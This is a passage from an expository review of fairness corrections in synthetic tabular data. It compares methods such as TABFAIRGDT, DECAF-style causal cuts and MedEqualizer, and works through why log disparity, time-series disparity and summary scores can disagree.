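*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) describes a correcting generator that builds a table one column at a time, with the protected attribute after the ordinary columns and the outcome last. For each column, it fits a decision tree, a series of questions about the earlier columns that sorts the real records into small sets called leaves. To fill in a synthetic record, it follows the questions to a leaf and draws a value in proportion to how often that value occurs among the real records there.

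The correction affects only the outcome. For each leaf, the method estimates how much reversing the leaf's prediction would narrow the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and how much accuracy this would cost. It picks the leaves that narrow the gap most for the accuracy lost, until the estimated gap closes. In those leaves it changes the probability p of a favourable outcome to

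p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.3, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62. With λ = 1, it becomes 0.2.

Panagiotou and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with λ at 1, its strongest setting. They trained a classifier on the synthetic records and compared how often it gave each group of real people a favourable prediction. The gap was 48 percent smaller, on average, than with a classifier trained on real records, and AUROC was less than 2 percent lower. One dataset, Adult, covers about 45,000 Americans, and its outcome is an income above $50,000. On Adult, AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.906 and the gap between men and women fell from 0.178 to 0.078, so a good part of the gap remained.

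Changing only the outcome also avoids absurd records. The Adult data contains no male wives or female husbands, but four of the five rival methods produced such records. Panagiotou and colleagues point out that similar mistakes would matter in medicine, where some conditions, such as testicular cancer, occur in only one sex.

### Why copying and correcting conflict

The Adult data also show that a correction makes the copy less accurate. By Panagiotou and colleagues' group sizes, 11.4 percent of the women and 31.2 percent of the men have high incomes. A fully corrected file must remove this gap of 19.9 points (calculated from unrounded rates), which a faithful copy must keep.

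The publisher of a corrected file has to choose a common rate. The table compares two choices, assuming the shares of men and women stay the same.

| | Faithful copy | Everyone at the overall rate | Everyone at the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with high incomes | 11.4% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| Men with high incomes | 31.2% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| Log disparity of high-income women | 0 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
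| Log disparity of high-income men | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the source | 0 | 0.087 | 0.065 |

Log disparity for sex alone is 0 in all three columns. When income also defines the subgroups, as survival did in the intensive-care study, the metric counts the correction as an error and classifies high-income women as highly over-represented.

The last column has a smaller total variation distance than the middle one, even though its rate for women is off by the full 19.9 points. Women make up only a third of the file, so changing their rate adds less to the distance than changing the men's rate by the same amount. A generator that minimizes this distance among fair distributions will therefore put the entire error on the smaller group.

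A partial correction only shares out the conflict. For any synthetic file,

source gap ≤ error in the women's rate + remaining gap + error in the men's rate.

If a user can accept an error of up to 5 points in each group's rate, at least 9.9 points of the 19.9-point gap must remain. To remove the gap completely, the errors in the two rates must add up to at least 19.9 points.

The conflict arises only for rules that require equal outcome rates. A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity, for instance, even if a larger share of men than women are high earners. Whether a gap in outcomes is unjust depends on the outcome. A lender may have good reason to remove a racial gap in approvals from its training data, but a file in which every group had the same rate of diabetes would mislead a doctor planning diabetes care.

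### The same corrections in ten generators

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what is lost when synthetic data is corrected. It starts from DECAF, a 2021 GAN that follows a causal graph, in which arrows run from each column to the columns it influences. DECAF generates each column from the columns that point to it. To cut an arrow from sex to income, it feeds the income step a randomly drawn sex instead of the record's own.

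DECAF offers three rules for what to cut:

- **Fairness through unawareness** cuts only the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome.
- **Conditional fairness** cuts every route between them except those through attributes the publisher considers legitimate. It might allow an effect of education on hiring that runs through a candidate's résumé, but not an effect of race on loans that runs through the postcode.
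- **Demographic parity** cuts every route.

Golob and colleagues built these rules into ten generators from four families. One family, which includes MST and PrivBayes, has no arrows and works from counts of pairs of columns, so they stopped those generators from measuring any pair that would complete a forbidden route. They made 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the outcome is reoffending within two years. Random variation between runs was about as large as the effects, so they compared each corrected run with an uncorrected one with the same dataset, generator, privacy level, choice of attributes and random seed.

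The results for Adult are below. The gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions for real people.

| Generator family | Gap: uncorrected | Gap: conditional fairness | Gap: demographic parity | AUROC: uncorrected | AUROC: conditional fairness | AUROC: demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair counts | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.640 |
| GANs | 0.164 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.770 | 0.612 | 0.535 |
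| Diffusion models | 0.159 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.805 | 0.622 | 0.493 |
| TabPFN | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.846 | 0.655 | 0.489 |

(TabPFN is a ready-made model for tables that predicts each column without further training.) Both rules narrowed the gap in every family, and on COMPAS too, though conditional fairness had less effect there. Cutting only the direct arrow had little effect on Adult, presumably because other columns, such as occupation, carry much of the same information.

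The AUROC columns show that, under demographic parity, classifiers trained on data from the diffusion models or TabPFN did no better than guessing, so the small gaps may be weak evidence of fairness. In a larger study of 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from lost accuracy alone. They randomly scrambled outcomes in the uncorrected files until the classifier's AUROC had fallen as much as it did under the correction. With TabPFN, this noise produced 98 percent of the gap reduction achieved with demographic parity and 82 percent of that achieved with conditional fairness. With diffusion models the figures were 96 and 75 percent. Noise is a less likely explanation for TABFAIRGDT's result on Adult, where the gap shrank by more than half and AUROC fell by only 0.02.

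A routine quality check would miss all this. Across the ten generators, conditional fairness changed the average distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns by only 0.001, and demographic parity by 0.003. These small changes are consistent with the arithmetic of the previous section because a table of 15 columns has 105 pairs, so an error of 0.087 in the one pair that links sex to income raises the average by less than 0.001.

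Users of a file could make the correction themselves, for example by adjusting a trained model's predictions. Golob and colleagues used MST to compare this with correcting the generator. On Adult, demographic parity in the generator left a gap of 0.006, and the best adjustment of predictions left 0.015. On COMPAS, the adjustment left a much smaller gap than the generator, 0.023 against 0.148. They still see an advantage in correcting the generator, because users of a public file can skip a correction that is left to them. But a researcher who wants to study the original disparity won't find it in the corrected file and can't restore it with weights.

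### Enlarging a small group

Some fairness methods change the size of a group instead of its outcomes. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* describes a generator that draws the protected attribute at random with equal probability, so about half of the people in the synthetic version of Adult are women. The paper states that this gives demographic parity "by construction", but if the generator is otherwise accurate, 11 percent of those women and 31 percent of the men will still have high incomes.

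With the generator's data, the lower group's rate of favourable predictions averaged 70% of the higher group's across three datasets, compared with 46% for real data. But average AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.860 for TabSyn, a generator without correction. As with the severed arrows, some of the improvement may come from lost information. The article warns that a model trained on corrected data may appear fair while operating in a biased world.

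*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) tested the two changes separately by adding synthetic records to four real datasets. The first strategy added women until they were as numerous as men, regardless of income. The second added records only until both sexes had the same proportion of favourable outcomes. In the Adult dataset, the first needs about 35 synthetic records for every 100 real ones, and the second about 9, all of them high-income women. The second strategy generally gave fairer predictions, which the researchers attribute partly to the smaller amount of synthetic data.

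Group sizes can also change without anyone asking for it. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave 200 hospital records to the language model GPT-4o and asked for new ones with similar distributions and a fair causal structure. Black patients made up 18.2 percent of the real data and 49.0 percent of the synthetic data, a log disparity of 1.46. Nagesh and colleagues call the new mix balanced when they report it, but list a skewed racial distribution among their limitations. The mix is balanced if the reference is equal shares, and skewed if the reference is the source data. The gap in favourable predictions fell from 0.065 to 0.001, while AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.644.

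Salarian and colleagues also enlarged small groups, but they did so to make the final synthetic file match the source, since generators tend to lose small groups. Their framework, MedEqualizer, finds combinations of gender, race and age with fewer than 150 patients in MIMIC-III and adds synthetic patients until each has 150. One filter rejects added records that lie outside the usual range of the real data, and another rejects a batch if a classifier can easily tell it from real patients. The generator then trains on the enlarged file and produces the final synthetic data.

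Salarian and colleagues tried this with three GANs and counted the subgroups whose share of the final data was within the 0.9 cut-off. The counts presumably cover all 80 combinations of race, gender, age and survival.

| Generator | Well represented, before | Well represented, after | Highly under-represented, before | Highly under-represented, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 | 44 | 25 | 12 |
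| CTGAN | 22 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| HealthGAN | 25 | 47 or 38 | 24 | 13 |

The article gives both figures for HealthGAN, in different paragraphs, without explaining the difference. Either would be an improvement.

The meaning of the improvement is less clear, because the final comparison uses the original shares, not the enlarged ones. For example, MedEqualizer raises a subgroup of 50 real patients to 150, which nearly triples its share of the training file. A perfect generator would reproduce that larger share, and the metric would class the group as highly over-represented. The group scores well only if the generator then loses about two-thirds of it. The method therefore offsets one error with another, and they cancel only if they happen to be the same size. A subgroup of 20 grows more than sevenfold and one of 140 hardly grows, regardless of how much of each the generator tends to lose.

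Some of the gains may also have a cause other than the extra records. With HealthGAN, Black patients who died went from highly under-represented to well represented at every age and in both sexes. But Black patients make up 7.6 percent of roughly 38,600 patients, an average of about 370 for each combination of age and sex. Most of these groups were therefore probably too large to receive any extra records. Their shares may have improved because other groups changed, or because the second training run happened to turn out better.

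If the goal is to match the source, a publisher could measure each group's shortfall in the generator's output and draw more records of that group to make it up, without having to guess how much the generator will lose. If the publisher instead wants to give small groups more weight than they have in the source, the original shares are the wrong reference, because a dataset that meets this goal will have a high log disparity against them.

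## When the metrics give opposite verdicts on the same data

Bhanot and colleagues applied both of their metrics to only one dataset, the American Time Use Survey. The intensive-care extract has no time series, and they report no log disparity for the autism claims. The published evidence that the two metrics can disagree therefore comes from a single comparison between the sleep records of about 30,000 Americans and HealthGAN's synthetic version of them.

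### The sleep survey, scored twice

The log disparity calculation does not use the sleep data. The code in RPI's *Synthetic Data Evaluation* groups the records by sex and age, counts them, and drops every other column. Two sexes and seven age groups make 14 combinations, and counting each sex and each age group on its own brings the total to 23 subgroups.

By this count the synthetic file did well. Both sexes and all seven age groups were adequately represented, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Bhanot and colleagues found only two exceptions among the combinations of sex and age. Women aged 75 and over were under-represented and men aged 25 to 34 were over-represented, but neither group received the more serious label.

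For time-series disparity, the researchers averaged each group's sleep for each day of the week and compared the real and synthetic averages. The results for three age groups show the conflict:

| Age group | Log disparity | Time-series disparity, correlation | Time-series disparity, directional symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 24 | adequate | adequate | adequate |
| 25 to 34 | adequate | adequate | under-represented |
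| 75 and over | adequate | highly under-represented | highly under-represented |

The oldest group's labels limit how closely its synthetic series can have matched the real one. A group is labelled "highly under-represented" only if its correlation is below 0.6. For directional symmetry, the limit is 0.8. A week has six day-to-day steps, so the synthetic series moved in the right direction on at most four of them.

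Someone who checked only log disparity would have had no reason to doubt that this file was suitable for research on sleep in old age. It has about the right number of older people, but their average week is wrong.

Splitting the oldest group by sex shows that the metrics disagree more about men than about women. Measured by correlation, men and women aged 75 and over were both highly under-represented. Log disparity showed no problem for the men, while for the women the two metrics differed only in how serious the problem was.

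The women's shortfall didn't show in the result for the whole age group, which can happen when extra men offset part of it. For example, suppose a real and a synthetic file each have 30,000 people. The real file has 1,000 women and 600 men aged 75 and over, and the synthetic file has 870 women and 620 men. The synthetic odds of being a woman in this age group are 0.87 times the real odds, which counts as under-represented, but the odds for both sexes together are 0.93 times the real odds, which counts as adequate.

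### A disagreement over one day

Time-series disparity alone gave conflicting results for people aged 25 to 34. The group passed when the resemblance score was correlation and failed when it was directional symmetry. Bhanot and colleagues take this as a reason to use several time-series scores together.

The failure probably results from a single day. The milder label, "under-represented", requires a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9. With six steps, the only ratio inside that range is 5 matches to 6, and 4 to 5 is exactly on its edge. Either way, the group matched one step fewer than everyone else. If its average had moved the other way on one day, the ratio would have been 1 and the two scores would have agreed.

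Even so, the scores can legitimately disagree, because correlation gives large movements more weight and directional symmetry counts every step equally. In the invented week from the section on patterns over time, average sleep from Monday to Sunday is 8.0, 8.2, 8.1, 8.3, 8.2, 9.0 and 9.4 hours. The difference between weekdays and the weekend accounts for 92 percent of the variance, but only one of the six steps, Friday to Saturday, crosses from weekday to weekend. A synthetic series that gets the weekend right and the weekdays wrong therefore has a high correlation and a low directional symmetry.

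The metrics can also conflict the other way. In a synthetic week of 8.0, 10.0, 8.1, 8.3, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4 hours, every daily change goes in the same direction as in the real week, so directional symmetry is a perfect 1. But the series has a false peak on Tuesday and almost no weekend rise, and its correlation with the real week is −0.05.

In their conference paper, Bhanot and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in the autism claims data, where HealthGAN's synthetic data scored worse only on directional symmetry.

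Directional symmetry is sensitive to chance, even in a survey this large. If the 30,526 real respondents were divided evenly, there would be about 620 people per age group for each day of the week, or about 310 of each sex. If individuals' sleep has a standard deviation of two hours, as in an earlier example, the change in average sleep from one day to the next has a standard error of about 7 minutes for an age group and 10 minutes for one sex within it. A true change of five minutes between two weekdays could easily have the wrong sign in either file.

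This may explain why the synthetic data did badly on directional symmetry for almost every combination when Bhanot and colleagues split the survey's age groups by sex. Men aged 35 to 64 were highly under-represented, for example, as were women aged 35 to 54 and 65 to 74. With shares, this pattern would be impossible, because the shares of the 14 combinations add up to 100 percent. If some are too low, others must be too high. Time-series disparity has no such constraint. It compares each small group with everyone else combined, whose average is much steadier because it covers about 4,000 people a day.

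Suppose the generator is perfect, both files have about 30,000 records, and average sleep truly rises by five minutes from one weekday to the next. The two files would then agree on the direction of that change only 58 percent of the time for one of the 14 small groups, compared with 94 percent for everyone else. Both percentages would be higher for larger changes, such as the weekend rise. So a file could "under-represent" nearly every group on small weekday changes without any fault in the generator.

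### What the remark about conflicting results refers to

Salarian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that log disparity and time-series disparity "can produce conflicting results", citing the 2021 article on fairness as evidence. They gave this as a reason to evaluate synthetic data with more than these two metrics. Their own experiments used only log disparity, so they didn't observe such a conflict.

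That article contains both conflicts described above, but the passage closest to the remark is about the smaller one. When Bhanot and colleagues write that results from "the two metrics" can be contrasting, they mean correlation and directional symmetry, and their example is the group aged 25 to 34. They describe the disagreement between log disparity and time-series disparity as a sign that counting people isn't enough when the data have a time dimension.

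Salarian and colleagues' remark is therefore true of its source, but it doesn't add a second case. It also treats two different problems as one. Correlation and directional symmetry both measure how well one curve follows another, so an analyst can reasonably ask which is the better measure. Log disparity and time-series disparity measure different things, so improving either one wouldn't resolve their disagreement about people over 75.

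### Two generators in opposite order

In the survey, the metrics conflict because the shares are good but the patterns are bad. Two hypothetical generators show that the reverse can also happen, and that the metrics can then rank the two in opposite order. In this example, a subgroup makes up 10 percent of the source data, and the synthetic series for everyone else has a correlation of 0.95 with the real one.

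Generator A gives the subgroup exactly 10 percent of the synthetic records but reproduces the subgroup's pattern with a correlation of only 0.5. Generator B gives the subgroup 6 percent of the records, with a correlation of 0.98.

For A, log disparity is 0 because the shares match. The rescaled correlations are 0.75 for the subgroup and 0.975 for everyone else, so

time-series disparity = ln(0.75 ÷ 0.975) = −0.26.

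For B, the odds are 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.064 in the synthetic data and 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 in the source, so

log disparity = ln(0.064 ÷ 0.111) = −0.55

time-series disparity = ln(0.99 ÷ 0.975) = 0.02.

| | Subgroup's share | Subgroup's correlation | Log disparity | Time-series disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Generator B | 6% | 0.98 | −0.55 | 0.02 |

Each generator gets the most serious label on one metric and passes the other. Even with correct arithmetic, a buyer would choose A using log disparity but B using time-series disparity.

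Comparing −0.55 with −0.26 doesn't show which generator is worse, even though both numbers are logarithms and share the same cut-offs. B's value means that the subgroup's odds are 57 percent of what they should be. A's value means that the subgroup's resemblance score is 77 percent of everyone else's. A given percentage loss of odds isn't necessarily as harmful as the same percentage loss of rescaled correlation. A's value also depends on the rescaling, which compresses differences. Without it, A's correlations of 0.5 and 0.95 would give a ratio of 0.53 and a logarithm of −0.64, and A would look worse than B.

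If a user weights B's records by the real shares, as described earlier, log disparity becomes 0 and time-series disparity stays at 0.02, because equal weights within a group don't change the group's average. For the same reason, weighting can't repair A.

The metrics are linked in one way, because a group that loses records has a noisier average, but the effect is small in a large file. Suppose a group's average sleep varies over the week with a standard deviation of half an hour, and sleep again varies between individuals with a standard deviation of two hours. If the real file has 700 of the group's members per day and an otherwise perfect generator supplies only 420, the expected correlation falls from 0.978 to 0.970. A generator can therefore lose 40 percent of a group's records with hardly any effect on time-series disparity.

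Real generators produce reversals like the one between A and B, though researchers have documented them with other measures. In the earlier census experiment, fitting separate models with MST made Black men's data more accurate but less useful for prediction. Perkonoja and colleagues found a reversal between two variables in one set of synthetic intensive-care records, although they compared all patients rather than subgroups. For blood pressure, the synthetic values followed the real ones fairly well, but the times of measurement didn't. For body weight, the measurement times matched the real ones as closely as two samples of real patients match each other, but the individual histories were erratic, as described earlier. Weight was therefore the better copy when judged by measurement times but the worse one when judged by individual histories.

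Another experiment suggests that correcting group shares may leave other faults in place. *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (2026) presents a private generator tested on five populations of 720 simulated patients. About 23 percent of the patients belonged to a protected group, and about 9 percent of all patients deteriorated suddenly. The generator sets a minimum share for protected-group patients who deteriorate, so that a model trained on its output has more of these rare cases to learn from.

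The extra cases didn't improve predictions for the group with the worse results. The experiment measured how well a model trained on synthetic patients placed those who deteriorated at the top of its ranking, using the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). For the group with the worse results, the average was 0.183, compared with 0.224 and 0.256 for two private generators without such a minimum. The paper concludes that equal sampling across groups does not ensure equal outcomes.

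The conclusion is a sound warning, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The generators differed in more than the minimum share, and each test set had only 109 patients, about 25 of them from the protected group. If that group deteriorated at the same rate as the other patients, two or three of its members did so in each test set.

### A flat pattern can make a fair copy look unfair

The survey result for people aged 75 and over may arise because their sleep varies little across the week. The same error lowers the correlation more when a series is nearly flat than when it varies a lot.

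Write s for the standard deviation of a group's true daily averages over the week. If the generator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the synthetic series has a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and its correlation with the real series is about

s ÷ √(s² + e²).

If the generator's errors are 0.3 hours (18 minutes) for every group, a group whose average varies by 1.0 hour over the week has a correlation of 1 ÷ √1.09, or 0.96. For a group whose average varies by 0.2 hours, the correlation is 0.2 ÷ √0.13, or 0.55. After rescaling, the ratio is 0.777 ÷ 0.979, or 0.79, and the time-series disparity is −0.23. The second group therefore counts as "highly under-represented", although the generator's errors are the same size for both groups.

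The table shows how the result changes with the weekly variation, with the comparison group's variation held at 1.0 hour and the errors at 0.3 hours.

| Group's weekly variation (standard deviation) | Correlation | Time-series disparity using correlation | Time-series disparity using root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 hour | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 hours | 0.86 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 hours | 0.55 | −0.23 | 0 |
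| 0.1 hours | 0.32 | −0.40 | 0 |

Root mean square error gives every row the same score because it measures only the size of the errors. Whether the flat group counts as unfairly treated therefore depends on which resemblance score is used.

The survey partly fits this account. The real averages for people aged 75 and over span only about one hour, compared with about three hours for people aged 15 to 24. Bhanot and colleagues observe that the synthetic averages were close to the real ones for both groups, and that the mismatch was often in the direction of change. Moderate errors around a nearly flat line would produce this pattern.

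The errors would still have to be fairly large to bring the correlation below 0.6, because e must be more than 1.33 times s. If the older group's averages fill the whole range from 11.5 to 12.5 hours, s is between about 0.27 and 0.5 hours, depending on the shape of the week, so the errors would have to be at least 20 to 40 minutes a day. That is only 3 to 6 percent of 12 hours, so the levels could still look close on a chart. If the youngest group's week had the same shape but three times the range, errors just large enough to lower the older group's correlation to 0.6 would lower the youngest group's only to 0.91.

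This reading is still possible, because the generator may have made larger errors for older people. The group's failure on directional symmetry as well as correlation doesn't settle the question. When the true day-to-day changes are small, small errors can reverse them, so a flat series tends to do badly on both scores.

Anyone could test the explanation by calculating the root mean square error for each age group from the survey files in RPI's repository. Similar errors for old and young would support the flat-series explanation, while clearly larger errors for the old would show that the generator was also less accurate for them.

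Even if the errors turned out to be equal, the correlation result would still reflect a real problem with the flat group's data. In the example with errors of 0.3 hours, that group's weekly variation is 0.2 hours in the real data and 0.36 in the synthetic data, so a researcher would conclude that these people's sleep varies almost twice as much over the week as it does. The same errors raise the other group's variation only from 1.0 to 1.04 hours. The two groups' data are equally good for estimating how long people sleep, but the flat group's data are much worse for studying how sleep changes over the week.

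### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

Log disparity and time-series disparity, the two metrics from Bhanot and colleagues, don't mathematically have to conflict. Bhanot and colleagues do cite a well-known theorem, which proves that some fairness rules can't all be satisfied at once, when they explain why fairness has so many definitions. But that theorem concerns a different problem.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the theorem in 2016. It concerns risk scores, such as a hospital's estimate of each patient's chance of dying within 30 days. They considered three properties that a fair score might have:

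- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in any group who receive a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for people with the outcome.** Those who die have the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for people without the outcome.** Those who survive have the same average score in every group.

By the theorem, a score can have all three properties only if the groups have the same outcome rate or the score predicts perfectly.

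The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the fraction of a group who die, y the average score of those who die and x the average score of those who survive. Calibration makes the average score for the whole group equal to p, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

Rearranging gives

x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p).

The two balance rules make x and y the same in every group, so the left side is the same too. The right side is the odds of dying, so the groups must have equal death rates. The only exception is y = 1, where the left side is undefined. The first equation then gives x = 0, so everyone who dies has a score of 1 and everyone who survives has a score of 0.

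Suppose the death rates are 20 and 40 percent, and a calibrated score averages 0.6 among those who die in each group. The equation then gives survivors an average score of 0.10 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. Survivors in the second group seem to be at much higher risk, and any adjustment that prevents this breaks one of the other two rules.

Log disparity and time-series disparity have no such equation between them. An exact copy of the source data satisfies both, however much the groups differ in size, death rate or sleep. Every subgroup has its real share, so every log disparity is 0. Every synthetic series is identical to the real one, so every resemblance score is 1 and every time-series disparity is 0. (Correlation is undefined for a perfectly flat series, but directional symmetry isn't.)

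That argument isn't enough by itself, because the theorem also makes an exception for perfect prediction. The more important difference is that even an imperfect synthetic file can satisfy both metrics. If every group has its real share, and the synthetic series for each group and for everyone outside it both have a correlation of 0.8 with their real counterparts, both metrics are 0 for every group. An imperfect risk score can't meet all of the theorem's fairness conditions when the groups' death rates differ.

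A developer can change either metric without affecting the other. Repeating every record of a subgroup three times raises its share but doesn't change its average series. The developer can also change the sleep times and keep everyone's sex and age, which alters the series but not the shares. A developer with generators A and B can draw as many records for the subgroup from B as A produced, which gives a log disparity of 0 and a time-series disparity of 0.02.

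Practical limits can still force a developer to choose between the two aims. A publisher can't release an exact copy, because it would expose the patients. A team that has trained only A and B, and can't combine their output, must accept one fault or the other. Privacy protection could also make the two aims conflict, since every quantity measured from the source data uses up some of the privacy budget. But one person changes a group's count by only 1, so a little noise protects the count, and getting the shares right need not reduce accuracy elsewhere by much.

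Other conflicts over synthetic data remain even with a better generator. If a group's share differs between the source and the population, no file can have a log disparity of 0 against both, as the previous section showed. The theorem also applies again when someone builds a risk score from the data. A perfect copy of a hospital's records preserves any difference in death rates between groups, so an imperfect score trained on it still can't have all three of the theorem's properties.

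## Whether one number can cover many kinds of bias

When metrics rank the same generators in opposite orders, a single score would make it simple to choose one. Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues (2023) argue for such a score in *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs*. An audit can produce dozens of measures on different scales, with high values good on some and bad on others, which can overwhelm reviewers and regulators. An index is easier to explain and lets people compare files. A regulator could also use it to hold developers accountable, by setting a minimum score in advance and checking whether they had met it.

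Training a generator also requires a single number. The training algorithm has to determine whether each change is an improvement, which is unclear when a change raises one score and lowers another. Bhanot and colleagues suggest adding a fairness metric as a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes.

The argument for reporting several scores is that the remedy depends on what has gone wrong and for whom. Reweighting the data can correct a group's share of it, but not errors in the group's sleep pattern, and a user can't fix either problem without knowing which group is affected. Bhanot and colleagues call their two metrics incomplete, and Salarian and colleagues add that the metrics can miss biases in other dimensions of the data.

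A single score has to summarize twice, first across subgroups and then across metrics.

### Errors that appear only in combinations

Suppose a real file is half women and half men, and half of each sex is over 65. Each of the four combinations then has 25 percent of the records. A generator produces this instead:

| | 65 and under | Over 65 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Men | 15% | 35% | 50% |
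| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Log disparity is exactly 0 for women, men, younger people and older people. For the combinations it is

35 percent cells: ln[(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75)] = +0.48

15 percent cells: ln[(0.15 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75)] = −0.64.

The odds of being an older woman are about half what they should be, and with cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.8 all four cells get the most serious labels. Averaging the four values doesn't help either, because the positive and negative errors nearly cancel, giving −0.08, which counts as adequate. Ignoring the signs gives an average of 0.56.

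Checking every pair of attributes would catch this error but could miss one involving three. For example, if half of each group also has a diagnosis, the real file has eight cells of 12.5 percent each. A generator could give 20 percent of the records to each cell with an odd number of the properties female, over 65 and diagnosed, and 5 percent to each of the other cells. Every combination of two attributes would still have its correct share of 25 percent. Checks on one or two attributes would therefore show no error, even though the log disparity is 0.56 in the larger cells and −1.00 in the smaller ones.

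The time-use survey contains a milder case. Both sexes and all seven age groups passed when sex and age were tested separately, but women aged 75 and over did not. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls fairness across single attributes "marginal" and fairness across their combinations "intersectional".

### The cost of checking every subgroup

The obvious response is to check every combination. In the MIMIC-III extract, a subgroup can have any of five races or leave race out, which gives six options. Gender gives three, age five and survival three. The number of subgroups is therefore

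6 × 3 × 5 × 3 − 1 = 269,

where the 1 is the option that leaves out everything and describes the whole file. (The earlier count of 89 didn't include survival.) Only 13 of these subgroups use a single attribute. Another 60 use two, 116 use three and 80 use all four.

Even if nothing were wrong with the file, tests at the 5 percent level without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction would flag about 13 of the 269 on average. These false alarms tend to cluster because the groups overlap. Men and women, for example, always pass or fail together.

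Each new attribute multiplies the number of subgroups and leaves fewer patients in each. The cohort that Salarian and colleagues used also records five types of insurance, and including them would raise the number of subgroups from 269 to 1,619. Asian patients make up 2.37 percent of the cohort, or about 915 people. Dividing them by gender, age, survival and insurance gives 80 cells with an average of 11 patients each.

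*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* points out that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. The largest of 269 disparities is likely to be exaggerated, because the groups with the largest measured disparities tend to be those whose random errors happen to be large.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a single number, the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy. This is the largest difference between a subgroup's share of one distribution and its share of another, over every combination of protected attributes. In the four-cell example it is 0.10. The method also identifies the subgroup with the largest difference, and *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes a software toolkit that reports it.

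The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but the number of records this method needs grows only linearly. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows why. To be 95 percent confident that the estimated shares of M subgroups are all within e of their true values, it is enough to have

ln(2M ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2e²)

records. For an error of 2 percentage points, that is about 4,600 records for one subgroup, 11,600 for 269 and 13,800 for 1,619.

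The search is efficient because it measures every error in percentage points, but this makes losses in small groups look minor. If a generator omits a group with 1 percent of the records and raises women's share from 50 to 52 percent, the discrepancy is 0.01 for the small group and 0.02 for women, so the search selects women. The log disparity is 0.08 for women and minus infinity for the missing group.

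*MESD* (2026) takes another approach to small groups in its metric for how consistently a model's predictions can be explained across subgroups. It shrinks noisy estimates, then summarizes the worst part of the distribution rather than relying on one group. Shrinking moves a group's estimate towards the overall one, and moves it further when the group has few people. For example, a group of ten people might score 0.40 when the overall score is 0.90. If the group's own result gets a weight of 0.2, its score becomes 0.80. Shrinking prevents many false alarms, but it also hides most of the problem if the generator does serve those ten people badly.

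### Averages, worst groups and gaps

Suppose a dataset has four groups of different sizes, and an analyst calculates a resemblance score for each group in three synthetic files.

| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 60% of records | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Group with 25% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Group with 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Group with 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Average weighted by size | **0.91** | 0.87 | 0.69 |
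| Average with equal weights | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.69 |
| Worst group | 0.50 | **0.72** | 0.67 |
| Largest gap | 0.46 | 0.18 | **0.03** |

File 1 is best by weighted average, although it represents the smallest group badly. File 3 is best by the largest gap between groups, although every group does better in File 2. The worst-group score avoids both mistakes here, but it depends on a single group, often one of the smallest, and wouldn't change if the data improved for every other group.

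A gap can also stay the same while every group benefits, so measuring only the gap can miss an improvement. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), classifiers first trained on synthetic X-rays were more accurate for all demographic subgroups. But for combinations of sex and race in the MIMIC X-ray data, the difference in AUROC between the best and worst subgroups was 0.149 both with and without the synthetic images.

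The gap also tends to grow with the number of groups. If every group has the same true score, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, the expected gap is 1.1 standard errors for two groups, 3.1 for ten and 3.9 for 25. An analyst who divides the data more finely will therefore tend to find a larger gap even when the true scores are equal. Two published gaps are hard to compare unless they cover the same number of groups of similar sizes.

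Counting the groups in each category, another common summary, can reverse a ranking as well. These are Salarian and colleagues' results for three generators before they enlarged the small groups:

| Generator | Well represented | Highly under-represented | Highly over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 | 25 | 17 |
| HealthGAN | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| CTGAN | 22 | 21 | 32 |

Counting well-represented groups ranks MedGAN best and CTGAN worst, while counting highly under-represented groups exactly reverses the ranking. The differences in the second count are small enough to be due to chance, but a publisher could use either count to support a choice. Both counts also give a group of 20 patients the same weight as a group of 2,000.

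### Synthetic survey respondents

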